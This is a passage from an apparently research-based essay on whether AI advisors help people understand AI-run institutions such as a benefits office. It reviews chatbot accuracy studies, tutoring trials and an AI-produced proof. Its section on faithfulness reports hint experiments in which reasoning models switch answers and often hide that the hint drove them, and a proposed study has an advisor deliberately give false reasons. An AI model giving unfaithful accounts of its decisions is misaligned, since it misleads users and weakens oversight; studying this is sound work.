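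People mostly asked about their household budgets, and the AI generally told them to cut back. The advice changed how their inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending. But the conversation did little to change their understanding of economic concepts, their uncertainty, or their explanations of what causes inflation. Gorodnichenko and Heil take this as a sign that households may know what is coming but not how to respond, and that guidance can show them how.

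The result is less encouraging for the claim that AI advisors are a remedy. The AI changed what people did with their money, but their understanding of the economy stayed about the same, so they would have been no better able to notice bad advice. Still, the study offers little evidence on whether AI *can* teach economics, since five minutes is very short and most people wanted help with a budget. *Central Bank Communication, Conversational AI, and Macroeconomic Expectations*, a trial in the AEA RCT Registry, is designed to address that question more directly. It will compare a single exchange with a more structured conversation among about 3,000 Americans and test whether their reasoning about interest rates improves.

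### Taking the advisor away

An unaided test can use any of the tasks above, from predicting outputs to choosing a rule change, as long as the person can't consult the advisor or copy from its explanation.

Hong and Roth's work with AI predictors includes a rough machine analogue. They trained small "student" models to imitate a larger model's answers, with or without its explanations, and then tested the students without them. Only the step-by-step reasoning consistently helped. Quoting the sentences that had most influenced an answer greatly helped the AI judge while it could see them, but this advantage did not reliably carry over to the students. Human memory works differently, but a claimant might similarly be able to apply a highlighted paragraph while it is in front of her and retain nothing from it afterwards.

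When to give the test depends on what people need the understanding for. An immediate test may mostly measure what they remember from minutes earlier. A delayed test shows what they have retained, but a year's delay would be too harsh for a claimant whose appeal lasts two months. It also seems fair to let people keep notes in their own words, since the claimant would have notes at a real hearing. A full transcript is different because it may contain the answer to every test question.

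Testing people without their AI advisor shows whether anyone could check its work, as an accountant can check a spreadsheet's arithmetic by hand if a total looks odd. A high score with the advisor can't show this, because it may be due entirely to the advisor. Researchers should measure aided performance too, since it is what counts for most everyday purposes if advisors are always available, just as we judge accountants on the work they do with a spreadsheet.

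### A test for an automated benefits decision

Researchers could test an advisor on software whose rules they wrote themselves, so that they know the real reason for every decision. Suppose the software refuses disability claims that lack a medical report from the past six months, as the law requires. To keep the backlog down, it also refuses every claim still open after 60 days, which the law does not allow. Both kinds of refusal letter cite insufficient evidence. The advisor can read the law and the software's records, so it can discover the 60-day rule.

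The participants should include people who have claimed benefits and advocates who help them, because these two groups need different amounts of understanding. Within each group, the researchers would randomly assign people to spend 40 minutes with the letter and the official guidance alone, with both documents and the AI advisor, or with both documents and a human welfare adviser. Comparing with people who had only the documents would show what the advisor added to what people could work out alone.

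Participants should write their own questions to the AI. Choukhmane and colleagues found, according to MIT Sloan, that AI financial advice was worse when people with low financial literacy wrote the prompts. With income and investment returns held constant, someone who followed that advice would have 4.11% less wealth at age 60 than someone who followed the advice given to high-literacy users. A test with expert-written prompts would therefore overstate the quality of the advice people get, especially for those who need it most.

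The researchers then remove the advisor, ask all participants how confident they feel, and have them predict the outcomes of 20 new claims. One claim might come from a man with a two-month-old medical report whose case has been open for 58 days because the office lost a form. A participant who has learned only the law will predict that he gets his money, but one who understands this office will expect a refusal in two days and know that he should press for a decision tomorrow.

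Participants then judge 20 finished decisions, half of them wrong, and the researchers report separately how often they accept right decisions and how often they reject wrong ones. Each participant also writes an appeal against one refusal, picks one of four rule changes to reduce wrongful refusals, and predicts what else that change would do. Welfare lawyers grade the appeals without knowing which participants had the advisor. An appeal that offers more medical evidence against a 60-day refusal should score badly, however well it reads.

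The researchers would make the AI advisor tell a random third of its users, falsely, that every refusal was due to missing evidence. These participants would also see ten past decisions, including refusals of claims with good reports, and the researchers would count how many notice that the decisions contradict the advisor's account. The researchers would have to tell these participants the truth afterwards and score them separately from those who received a true account.

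Such a study would need to be much larger than Palod and colleagues'. If each person makes 20 yes-or-no judgements, luck alone makes individual scores vary by about 11 percentage points, and differences in ability might raise this to 15. The standard error of the difference between two groups would then be about 4 points with 25 people per group. With 200 per group it would be 1.5 points, small enough to detect a 5-point difference fairly reliably.

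Six weeks later, participants would be tested on new claims under the same rules. Half of them should skip the immediate test, because taking it is practice and would make the advisor's effect look more lasting than it is. Finally, everyone who had the advisor would get it back for one more set of claims.

If the remedy claim is right, advocates who used the honest advisor should do better on the 60-day cases than those who had only the documents, when both groups work without help, and they should keep most of their lead after the six weeks. If the lead appears only when the advisor comes back, people have a useful service but no way to check it. To pass, claimants would only need to see that the stated reason doesn't fit their own file, and take the letter and the dated medical report to an advocate before the appeal deadline.

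## Whether the advisor's account of the system is true

In the proposed study, some people would have an advisor that falsely blames every refusal on missing evidence. A real advisor could give the same false account without anyone planning it, by accepting the reasons given in the refusal letters without question. How often that happens depends on what the advisor can examine and how accurately it reports what it finds.

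### What an advisor can examine

Suppose a welfare lawyer asks an advisor how the benefits office decides claims, and the office, as in the study, unlawfully refuses every claim still open after 60 days. The published rules are the easiest evidence to get, but they would mislead the advisor because they describe how the office is supposed to decide.

The code would show the 60-day rule if a programmer had written it in. But the software may have learned from past cases that refusing old claims keeps the backlog down. In that case, the code would show only how programmers trained the software, because the rule would be spread across millions of numbers that the training produced. The advisor might also be reading a version of the code that the office no longer runs.

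Logs cover real cases, but only in the categories their designers chose. If the log has "insufficient evidence" for both kinds of refusal, an advisor that counts the entries will get the wrong answer. Outcomes would help more, since a graph of refusals by age of claim would jump at day 60, but they are weaker evidence about causes. If one region had twice as many refusals as another, the software might be treating that region's residents unfairly, or the region might have too few doctors to write reports. A claimant also has only her own outcome, so her advisor couldn't draw the graph unless the office opened its records.

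Interpretability tools examine the model itself. LIME, an older, widely used one, makes many small changes to a single case, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. It might show that the age of the claim mattered most to a refusal. But the formula holds only for very similar cases, and if old claims also tend to have more missing forms, the tool may attribute the refusal to the wrong factor. Other tools look for patterns of activity inside a neural network that correspond to concepts, and a person or another AI then has to decide, possibly wrongly, what each pattern represents.

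If the office runs on a language model, the advisor can also ask the model for its reasons. This is easy and the answers are clear, but they may have little to do with the decision. *AI and Elections* (2026), a study of chatbot answers to voters by the nonprofit States United, contains an unintended example. Partway through the study, Google's AI search stopped writing summaries for many election questions and returned only links. When the researchers asked it why, it replied that the change would improve accuracy, reduce hallucinations and make AI search easier to monetise. The study treats the mention of money as notable but gives no indication that the chatbot had access to Google's decisions. The chatbot could have put together the same answer from what people write about Google.

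### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A stated reason is faithful if it produced the decision, whether or not it is a good reason. Suppose software refuses a man's claim because it has been open for 61 days, but the refusal letter cites his lack of a medical report. He does lack one, and that is a legally sound reason to refuse him. But if he gets a report and applies for a review, he will lose again because the software refused him for the 61 days.

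Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argued that a model's account of its own answer never explains how the model produced it. When someone asks a model why it gave an answer, the model runs again and produces more text, with no record of the calculations behind the first answer. Sarkar called such statements "exoplanations", because they come from outside the process they seem to describe. Sarkar mentions the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that the cases were real.

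Sarkar was right that fluent reasons don't prove an explanation is true, but the paper's title is too strong. The same model produces both the answer and the later explanation, so the tendencies that shaped the answer can also shape a prediction of what would have changed it. A model might therefore describe its own behaviour correctly without observing how it works. Researchers can test whether it does, and have done so a good deal since 2024.

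One method is to plant a hint. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 reasoning models. Each model answered each question first without a hint and then with one pointing to a wrong answer, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favoured it. If the model switched to the hinted answer, Young counted it as influenced, and another AI judged whether the model's written reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint.

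The models changed their answers in response to written hints 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Yanda Chen and colleagues found lower rates in 2025, 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, but the two studies can't show how much models have improved. Young also tested DeepSeek-R1 and got 74.8%, and attributes the higher rate to more explicit hints, a looser standard for acknowledgement and possible updates to the model.

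The figures also depend heavily on which classifier judges the reasoning. Young ran a second classifier, which first searched the reasoning for telltale words and passed only the unclear cases to AI judges. It put the overall rate at 82.6% and moved one model, Qwen3.5-27B, from seventh place to first. The results for the professor hint suggest why. Models acknowledged it 97.3% of the time under the second classifier, but only 53.9% under the stricter judge. They seem to have nearly always mentioned the professor, but often did not say that the professor's opinion had decided their answer. A refusal letter could mislead in the same way if it listed every factor in the case without saying which one decided it.

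The stricter judge gave the lowest rate, 35.5%, to a hint that the model had chosen the wrong answer in an earlier conversation. Only 650 of 5,976 attempts with this hint produced a switch, so some of the switches may have happened by chance. The result still matters for appeals, because an AI that reviews a claim it has already refused is in much the same position as a model given this hint. The earlier refusal could influence the new decision without appearing in the reasons the AI gives.

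Most people will never see a model's reasoning. In a rougher count based on keywords, when a hint influenced a model, its reasoning mentioned the hint about 87.5% of the time and its final answer did so 28.6% of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement. The prompt may instead explain the gap, because it told the models to select one answer and did not ask them to justify it. Either way, an advisor that can read only the office's letters has much worse evidence than one that can also read the reasoning behind them.

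Another method is to have a model show what would have changed its answer. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, had ten models classify a text, for example as a positive or negative film review. Each model then edited the text as little as possible to flip its own verdict, and classified the edited version. The explanation counted as faithful if the verdict flipped. Larger models did better, with each doubling in size adding about 12 percentage points.

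This is good evidence against the idea that models have no information about their own decisions, but film reviews are an easy case. Any reader would expect changing "a delight" to "a bore" to flip the verdict, so a model can pass using general knowledge of reviews. A harder test would give the model an odd habit, such as marking down long reviews, and check whether the model revealed it. Kalyvas and colleagues also found that asking models to identify their key reasons before editing made the edits look more like human reasoning but made them *less* faithful. An office that tuned its software to give reasons people found sensible could easily make those reasons less faithful too.

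The two studies disagree about the effect of model size. Young found almost no relationship between size and how often a model acknowledged hints. The studies could both be right if larger models are better at identifying what drives their answers, but training determines whether they mention it. Neither study tested the leading models of late 2026, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) shows how much the meaning of "faithful" can vary. It has a model read its own explanation and rewrite it to support another answer, then checks whether the model changes its answer. This is a useful test of whether the explanation can influence the model, but an explanation could do that without having played any part in the original decision.

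For an advisor, this matters only when the evidence is a system's explanation of itself. An advisor with the office's logs and outcomes doesn't have to rely on the software's account of itself, and Sarkar accepted that citations and separate checking tools can provide real explanations. But when the lawyer asks the advisor why it blamed the 60-day rule, it may describe its own thinking instead of pointing to the graph, which she could look at herself. That description is another self-explanation, and it may not be faithful.

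### How accurate AI accounts of public matters are

An advisor can also get things wrong. Nobody seems to have measured how accurately advisors describe AI-run systems, but several groups have tested chatbots on news, government services and elections, where researchers can look up the right answer.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, is the largest study of chatbots' answers to questions about news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded 2,709 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found a significant problem in 45% of them. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, for example when a cited article did not support the claim. Accuracy problems affected 20%, and 14% lacked context that a non-expert would need. Chatbots did best on simple facts. Excluding sourcing, 9% of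 answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had significant problems, compared with 46% of answers about how Donald Trump had calculated his tariffs. The tariff question is much closer to an advisor's job because it is about how an institution reached a decision.

These results are from the free versions of chatbots available in mid-2025, and the graders worked for organisations that compete with chatbots for readers. The EBU reports that, on the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with significant problems had already fallen from 51% to 37% since an earlier round.

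In autumn 2025, States United asked ChatGPT and Google AI common questions about voting in six states and found factual errors in 8.2% and 6.9% of their answers, respectively. By early 2026, it found none in three of those states. But in May 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported a test by the company Forum AI in which nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained at least one factual error.

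The most careful election study falls in between. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six models on questions about voting in ten states in June and compared the answers with a reference the researchers compiled from official sources. About 12% of the English answers were wrong or outdated, and another 16% were correct at the core but left out something a voter needed. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time, while Meta's Muse Spark did so 61% of the time. The researchers deliberately chose states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or controversies. The chatbots would probably do better in the country as a whole, but people may need an advisor most when the rules have just changed.

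In October 2026, a month before the midterm elections, Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots and AI search tools with questions that people often type into Google (2026: *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*). It found that 13.9% of answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. On these questions, a third of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated, as were a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. NPR covered the test (McQue 2026: *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*), and OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

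These tests used different questions, products and definitions of an error, so their results don't form a trend, but they do show that a chatbot's accuracy depends heavily on the product and the question. Chatbots have become good at resisting false claims, at least in single questions. De la Fuente and colleagues also asked leading questions about matters such as noncitizen voting, and no model endorsed the misleading claim more than 4% of the time. Chatbots may be worse at catching a user's innocent mistake. In *Can you trust AI?*, Laughlin asked ChatGPT how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for a tax-free British savings account, and it gave advice without pointing out that the limit was £20,000.

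*We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) analysed more than 3,000 guides that six chatbots wrote for addresses in every American county. One guide listed a Missouri Senate race that did not exist. The chatbots had often copied mistakes from websites that also appeared to be partly written by AI, which bears directly on the claim that AI advisors are a channel of disempowerment. A voter who followed the citation would have found the same mistake there, and would have had no way of knowing that neither account came from an election office.

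It's hard to say how these error rates carry over to a benefits office. Voting rules are public and were written by people, so they should be easier to describe than software that learned its own rules. But an advisor with the office's logs could work from much better evidence than a chatbot searching the web. It also matters what people would use instead of an advisor. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that people who researched political issues with a chatbot improved their knowledge as much as people who searched the internet.

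### Details the advisor leaves out

An account can be accurate and still mislead. Suppose the benefits office refuses 1,000 claims a month, 900 because they lack a recent medical report and 100 because of the 60-day rule. If an advisor says the office mostly refuses people for lack of a recent report, that is true, but it leaves out the 60-day rule.

This account is all a woman about to apply needs, because she should get a report. But it is disastrous for a man with a good report whose claim has been open for 58 days, because he will conclude that he is safe. It could also mislead the minister, who might pay for more doctors so that more claimants can get reports. If staff then take longer to process the extra paperwork, more claims will reach day 60 and refusals may go up.

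A simplification is true enough for a purpose if adding the missing details would not change what the person should do or expect. The same sentence can therefore be fine for one user and harmful to another, so an advisor has to know what each person wants the answer for. People often can't tell the advisor this. The man with the 58-day-old claim, for example, has no reason to mention the date because he doesn't know it matters.

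Chatbots often drop this kind of detail. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Even when the prompt asked for accuracy, most models stated the findings more broadly than the researchers had, and three of them did so in 26% to 73% of cases. A model might, for instance, turn a result about the patients in one trial into a claim about patients in general. Newer models tended to do worse, though the newest ones tested were from early 2025.

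Chatbots make the same mistake in answers about people's rights. The fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, but Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that several models gave a single rule for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between its four nations. Which?, a British consumer organisation, found chatbots telling passengers that airlines owe compensation only for delays that are directly the airline's fault. The rules on extraordinary circumstances are more complicated, and a passenger who believed this might not claim.

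Longer answers can be more accurate but harder to use. Britain's Open Data Institute tested 11 models on questions about government services and found the answers so wordy that they could overwhelm people. But when the researchers made the models give shorter answers, those answers sometimes contained more errors. The researchers also rarely got "I don't know" as an answer.

Someone has to choose which details to keep, as human lawyers and journalists do all the time. An AI advisor's choice may depend heavily on what is easy to find. An expert interviewed by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) thought that chatbots had become more accurate about elections but probably favoured candidates who say more in the local press and on social media. Campaign strategists had noticed this and were publishing more material in formats that chatbots pick up more readily, such as bullet points. Commercial pressures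 can also affect which details an advisor keeps.

A person who reads the full record of refusals might notice the odd cluster at day 60 without looking for it. If she reads only the advisor's summary, she loses that chance and much of her ability to contest the system, because the cases worth contesting are usually exceptions, which a summary drops first. Checking the advisor's statements won't help her, since they are all true. She would have to ask what it left out, which is easier if the advisor routinely lists exceptions and points to the records it used.

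A fact-check can miss what an answer leaves out. ChatGPT made no factual errors in States United's test, but when the researchers asked who was running for governor, 88.9% of its answers omitted at least one declared candidate. Arizona had at least nine, and every answer about that race was incomplete. ChatGPT mentioned a state election website in only 39.4% of its answers overall, and it almost never linked to one when the question was about candidates. A voter could have confirmed that everyone ChatGPT named was running and still never have heard of the candidate she would have preferred.

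## Evidence that AI can teach people what AI systems know

An advisor that only answers questions may never learn that a man's disability claim is two days short of the office's 60-day limit. A human welfare adviser would ask him when he applied. An AI advisor could ask too, so he wouldn't have to know the right question in advance. It could also teach him by continuing to ask and explain until he could work out for himself what the office would do.

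### An advisor that finds out what a person knows

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose something close to this in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*. Most interpretability, the study of how AI models work, is "inspective", meaning that researchers open up a model and examine its parts. In agentic interpretability, the model helps the user gradually understand it better over a conversation of many turns. It works out what the user knows and misunderstands, and uses this to choose what to explain next, including things the user didn't ask about.

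Kim and colleagues mostly have in mind a model that explains itself, but an advisor could teach people about a benefits office in the same way. Suppose the claimant's first answers suggest he thinks every refusal is about medical evidence. The advisor could show him a refused claim that had a recent medical report, ask what else might explain the refusal, and give him a hint if he got stuck. The principle comes from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that people learn most from tasks they can't yet do alone but can do with guidance.

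A conversation might also ease the trade-off the Open Data Institute found between wordy answers and short ones that were sometimes less accurate. Without information about the user, a model has to include everything or guess what to include. Once the conversation has shown what the user already understands, the model can keep each answer short and leave the rest for later.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a cooperative model. They see the present as a chance for people to catch up, while most models are cooperative and know little that people don't. A conversation can also miss important behaviour, so they recommend inspective methods for high-stakes work such as looking for hidden goals. This is a serious limit for an advisor, because a friendly conversation about disability law could miss a problem like the office's unlawful 60-day rule.

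This kind of teaching is hard to evaluate because the user's replies are part of the method, so no two users get the same lesson. Kim and colleagues suggest that language models could partly stand in for users. Hong and Roth's results are a reason for caution, since their AI judge's predictions often differed from those of their volunteers. Kim and colleagues offer hypothetical examples but no experiment, so evidence that such teaching works has to come from elsewhere.

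### Lessons in subjects that people already understand

*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 194 students in an ordinary physics course at Harvard. Each student learned one topic from an AI tutor at home and another in a class built around solving problems in groups. The median learning gain with the tutor was more than double the gain from the class. This is impressive because the class was already a good one by the standards of education research. But students were tested straight after the lessons, so the results don't measure what they will remember at the end of term.

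*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, some with an AI tutor that gave hints instead of answers, and some with no AI. The chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutor by 127%. All the students then took an exam without AI. Compared with students who had practised without AI, those who had used the chatbot scored 17% lower and those who had used the tutor scored about the same.

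Together, the trials suggest that an AI can teach well, that its design matters a great deal, and that people's scores while using the AI are a poor measure of what they have learned. Both trials used models from 2023, and current ones may teach better. The researchers and teachers also put correct solutions into both tutors' instructions, which nobody could do for an advisor on an AI-run system whose rules no person knows, such as a benefits office.

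### Teaching chess champions something new

The best evidence that AI can teach people something no person knows comes from chess. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became much stronger than any human player by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract some of what AlphaZero had learned and teach it to grandmasters.

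AlphaZero chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. In a given position, the researchers took the line of play that the search preferred and several lines that it had rejected. Along each line they recorded the network's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes internally. They then looked for a direction in those numbers, *v*, that set the preferred line apart:

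minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every move t

z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations *t* moves into the preferred line and a rejected one. The condition requires the preferred line to score at least as high on *v* at every step. For plans that work by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the entries in *v*, keeps most entries at zero. Each solution is a candidate concept that AlphaZero's plan has more of than the alternatives, found without anyone having to name it first. To find advanced concepts, the researchers used positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move.

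Many of the candidate concepts were familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them in two stages. The first tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that seldom agreed with the finished one on positions illustrating the concept. The researchers trained the weaker version on some of these positions and tested it on others, to see whether it learned more than it did from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second kept only concepts that could be reconstructed better from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in grandmasters' games. It removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving fewer than two in a hundred of the original candidates.

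The pupils were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred lines of play, without names for the concepts or explanations in words. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts without AlphaZero's solutions. A puzzle counted as solved if the player chose AlphaZero's move.

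| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, the grandmasters solved 25% of the puzzles before studying AlphaZero's concepts and 47% afterward. In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed his bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, to provoke a pawn move near the black king, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. This seems to waste a move, but with the pawn advanced, White can give up the queen a few moves later and come out ahead. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four new ones afterward.

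This was an unaided test of prediction on new cases, and the players improved, but the size of the gain is much less certain than the paper suggests. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. They also report that scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Since players solve whole numbers of puzzles, that pattern implies a standard error of at least about 0.32. The gain is still probably more than luck.

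The grandmasters also had no comparison group. The researchers in effect created one for the weaker version of AlphaZero by also training it on random positions, but they gave no grandmaster random AlphaZero games to study. The players may have learned only to look for strange moves. The researchers raise this possibility and respond that world champions look for strange moves anyway, which is reasonable but hard to check with four people. They call the result a proof of concept.

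This proof of concept counts against the idea that superhuman knowledge is inherently beyond people. It is much weaker evidence of how far teaching could go, because the researchers could discard any concept that was hard to teach, while a claimant needs to learn whichever rule decided his case. The pupils were also among the best in the world at learning chess.

An advisor would have some advantages over this study's very basic teaching method. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves and see how AlphaZero replies. Similarly, a benefits office could let an advisor run altered claims through its software. A welfare lawyer could then change a claim's age from 59 days to 61, see an approval become a refusal, and learn the 60-day rule from the software's behaviour rather than from the advisor's description.

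### A proof that experts came to understand

The chess grandmasters could learn to find a move without being able to say what the concept was, but in one case from mathematics, people can explain in detail what they learned from an AI. The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, open since 2008, concerns polynomials that take a string of bits and return a number between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit is the average squared change in that number from flipping the bit. Under the conjecture, some bit always has an influence of at least a fixed power of v/d, where *v* is the polynomial's variance and *d* its degree, however long the string is.

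This matters for quantum computing because if a quantum computer looks at a string *T* times, its probability of answering yes is such a polynomial, with a degree of at most 2T. An ordinary computer can estimate that probability by reading the most influential bit, then the most influential of those left, and so on until the remaining bits hardly affect it. So on yes-or-no questions about random strings, a quantum computer can't use exponentially fewer looks than an ordinary computer needs.

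In November 2026, a startup called Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. Its research system ran many instances of a non-public Anthropic model, which searched for existing ideas, proposed new ones and tested them. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the system had a complete proof on the third day, and Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it. The full paper, Turturean (2026), *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, discloses that AI models produced its mathematical statements and wrote its first draft.

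The Lean certificate showed that the theorem is true but did not help anyone understand why. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman draws this distinction in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this belief "basically an appeal to authority" until he has studied a proof and convinced himself.

In *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, four specialists at MIT and Stanford reorganise the proof around four main steps and connect each to earlier work (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026). The proof centres on fractional certificates. A certificate for one input gives each bit a weight. For any other input, the weights of the bits where the two inputs differ must add up to at least the difference in the polynomial's value. Earlier work had shown that low-degree polynomials have certificates with a small total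 weight, of order d² for degree d. The new part of the proof shows that if a polynomial has certificates with a small total weight, some bit must be influential, whatever the degree.

The exposition is good evidence of understanding because it makes points that someone who had only memorised the proof couldn't make. Blanc and colleagues identify the only step that uses the polynomial's low degree. They also explain that the argument could be adapted if a key inequality used the median cost of a certificate instead of an average, but that a version using the maximum wouldn't be enough, because the certificates for some inputs have extremely high cost.

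They also chose to prove a weaker result, and leaving out the refinements made the main ideas easier to see. Turturean proves that the influence is at least a constant times v^(5/2)/d⁶, while the exposition proves only that it is at least a constant times v⁸/d¹². Either bound is enough to prove the conjecture.

The four used Anthropic's public models while working on the exposition, so the test doesn't show how much they could have explained on their own. But they knew the subject well enough to judge the models' answers, because they had proved a special case of the conjecture's main consequence in August 2026.

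Most people who believe the theorem will rely on experts like these. Scott Aaronson, one of the two computer scientists who posed the conjecture, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that he hadn't yet understood the proof. He believed it because it had a Lean certificate and human experts had gone over it and understood it. Hardwig's chain of trust works as it should here, since it ends with people who have examined the evidence, and Aaronson had referred the company to them.

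### What an institution would need

A Lean certificate doesn't always help people understand a proof. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). One proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous claim about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the first reactions of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years. She found the paper "impossible to read" without AI help and its central construction "alien craziness". She made some progress by asking a chatbot, which pieced together two of the claims she needed from different parts of the paper.

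That was after one evening, and the proof may become clear with time. But the Aaronson-Ambainis proof had the advantage of being close to what people already knew. Turturean calls it elementary and credits several human works for ideas behind its steps. If an AI learns to run an office from millions of cases, there is no particular reason to expect its rules to resemble anything in a welfare lawyer's training.

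A proof also stays the same while people study it. If an office retrains its software every month, an explanation of how the software works that took experts six weeks to produce may be wrong by the time they publish it. Lean had confirmed every step of the proof, so the standard was clear and the experts could concentrate on the ideas. A program can check narrow questions about a benefits office, such as whether refusals jump at day 60, but no program can certify that the office treats people fairly. The company also wanted outsiders to read its proof, while an office that breaks the law has a strong reason to keep its records closed.

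Institutions can have some of these features, though. Robodebt's averaging rule was fixed and simple, and anyone with payslips could check it against a real case. Community organisations were keen to expose it and understood the problem within months. A government could make AI-run systems easier to study by keeping each version in use for a set period, giving outside experts a copy to experiment on, and paying them for the work.

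Their time would still be scarce. Four specialists worked on the Aaronson-Ambainis proof without payment from the companies involved, largely because it was a famous problem in their field. Even in mathematics, Aaronson says he is fatigued by the flood of solutions and wonders when, if ever, people will have time to digest them all. Few people would volunteer to study repeated revisions of a disability claims model. AI advisors could reduce the work by finding the relevant records and running the experiments, but somebody would still have to learn the result.

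### The case for building tools for reasoning early

Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), by Lukas Finnveden, sets out a programme for using AI to improve "epistemics", the ways that people and institutions find out what is true. Finnveden wants AI to get better at understanding and predicting the world relative to its other abilities, especially its ability to build new technology. He also wants AI to be better at persuading people of true things than of false ones, and society to adopt practices that help people trust AI's findings only as much as they deserve.

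One proposal is for independent evaluators to publish reports on how truthful popular AI systems are and whether they contradict themselves when talking to different audiences. Another is a law against paying other companies to make their AI more favourable to the payer. Finnveden also suggests testing whether people get better or worse at answering questions about a topic after talking to an AI about related topics. If they get worse, the AI may be systematically misleading them, even if each of its statements is true. At the benefits office, this test could catch an advisor that described the medical evidence rule perfectly but never mentioned day 60.

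Finnveden thinks work on such tools could matter most if it starts early, partly because people who reason well are better at recognising and choosing good tools for reasoning. Bad reasoning can reinforce itself in the same way, and trust lock-in would be an extreme case. He also expects people to be more willing to adopt a truth-seeking method before they know what it will find. A minister who assumes her office obeys the law might let an independent advisor read its records today. If she already knew about the 60-day rule, she might find reasons to refuse. That is plausible, given that officials misled the Ombudsman over Robodebt.

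Finnveden presents these as plausibility arguments and considers them less solid than the case that AI will have a huge effect on how people form beliefs. The mathematical success is less encouraging because, as he acknowledges, people can usually find out quickly whether a technology works, but judging policy and strategy requires them to weigh messy evidence and correct for political bias. A government may wait years to find out whether an AI's advice on welfare policy was good, whereas Lean can reject a false proof within minutes. Companies will probably improve AI fastest where feedback is quick, so he favours projects that industry has little incentive to pursue and that more computing power won't make unnecessary.

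The programme could also succeed without people understanding much more than they do now. Forethought defines its goal as having well-informed people *or AI systems* make the important decisions, while Kim and colleagues value human understanding for its own sake. Finnveden notes that as delegating to AI gets easier, people may have less reason to form sensible beliefs themselves, because AI will make the decisions that affect their power. For example, an advisor could find the 60-day rule and report it to another AI that corrects the software, which would improve the minister's office without helping her understand it.

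## Illusions of understanding from fluent AI explanations

A man who has just read a clear explanation of why the benefits office refused his claim will usually feel that he understands the decision. He has to rely mostly on that feeling when deciding whether to ask more questions, because nobody will test what he understands without help. If the feeling is unreliable, even a true explanation can leave him less prepared than he thinks.

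### Rating, explaining and rating again

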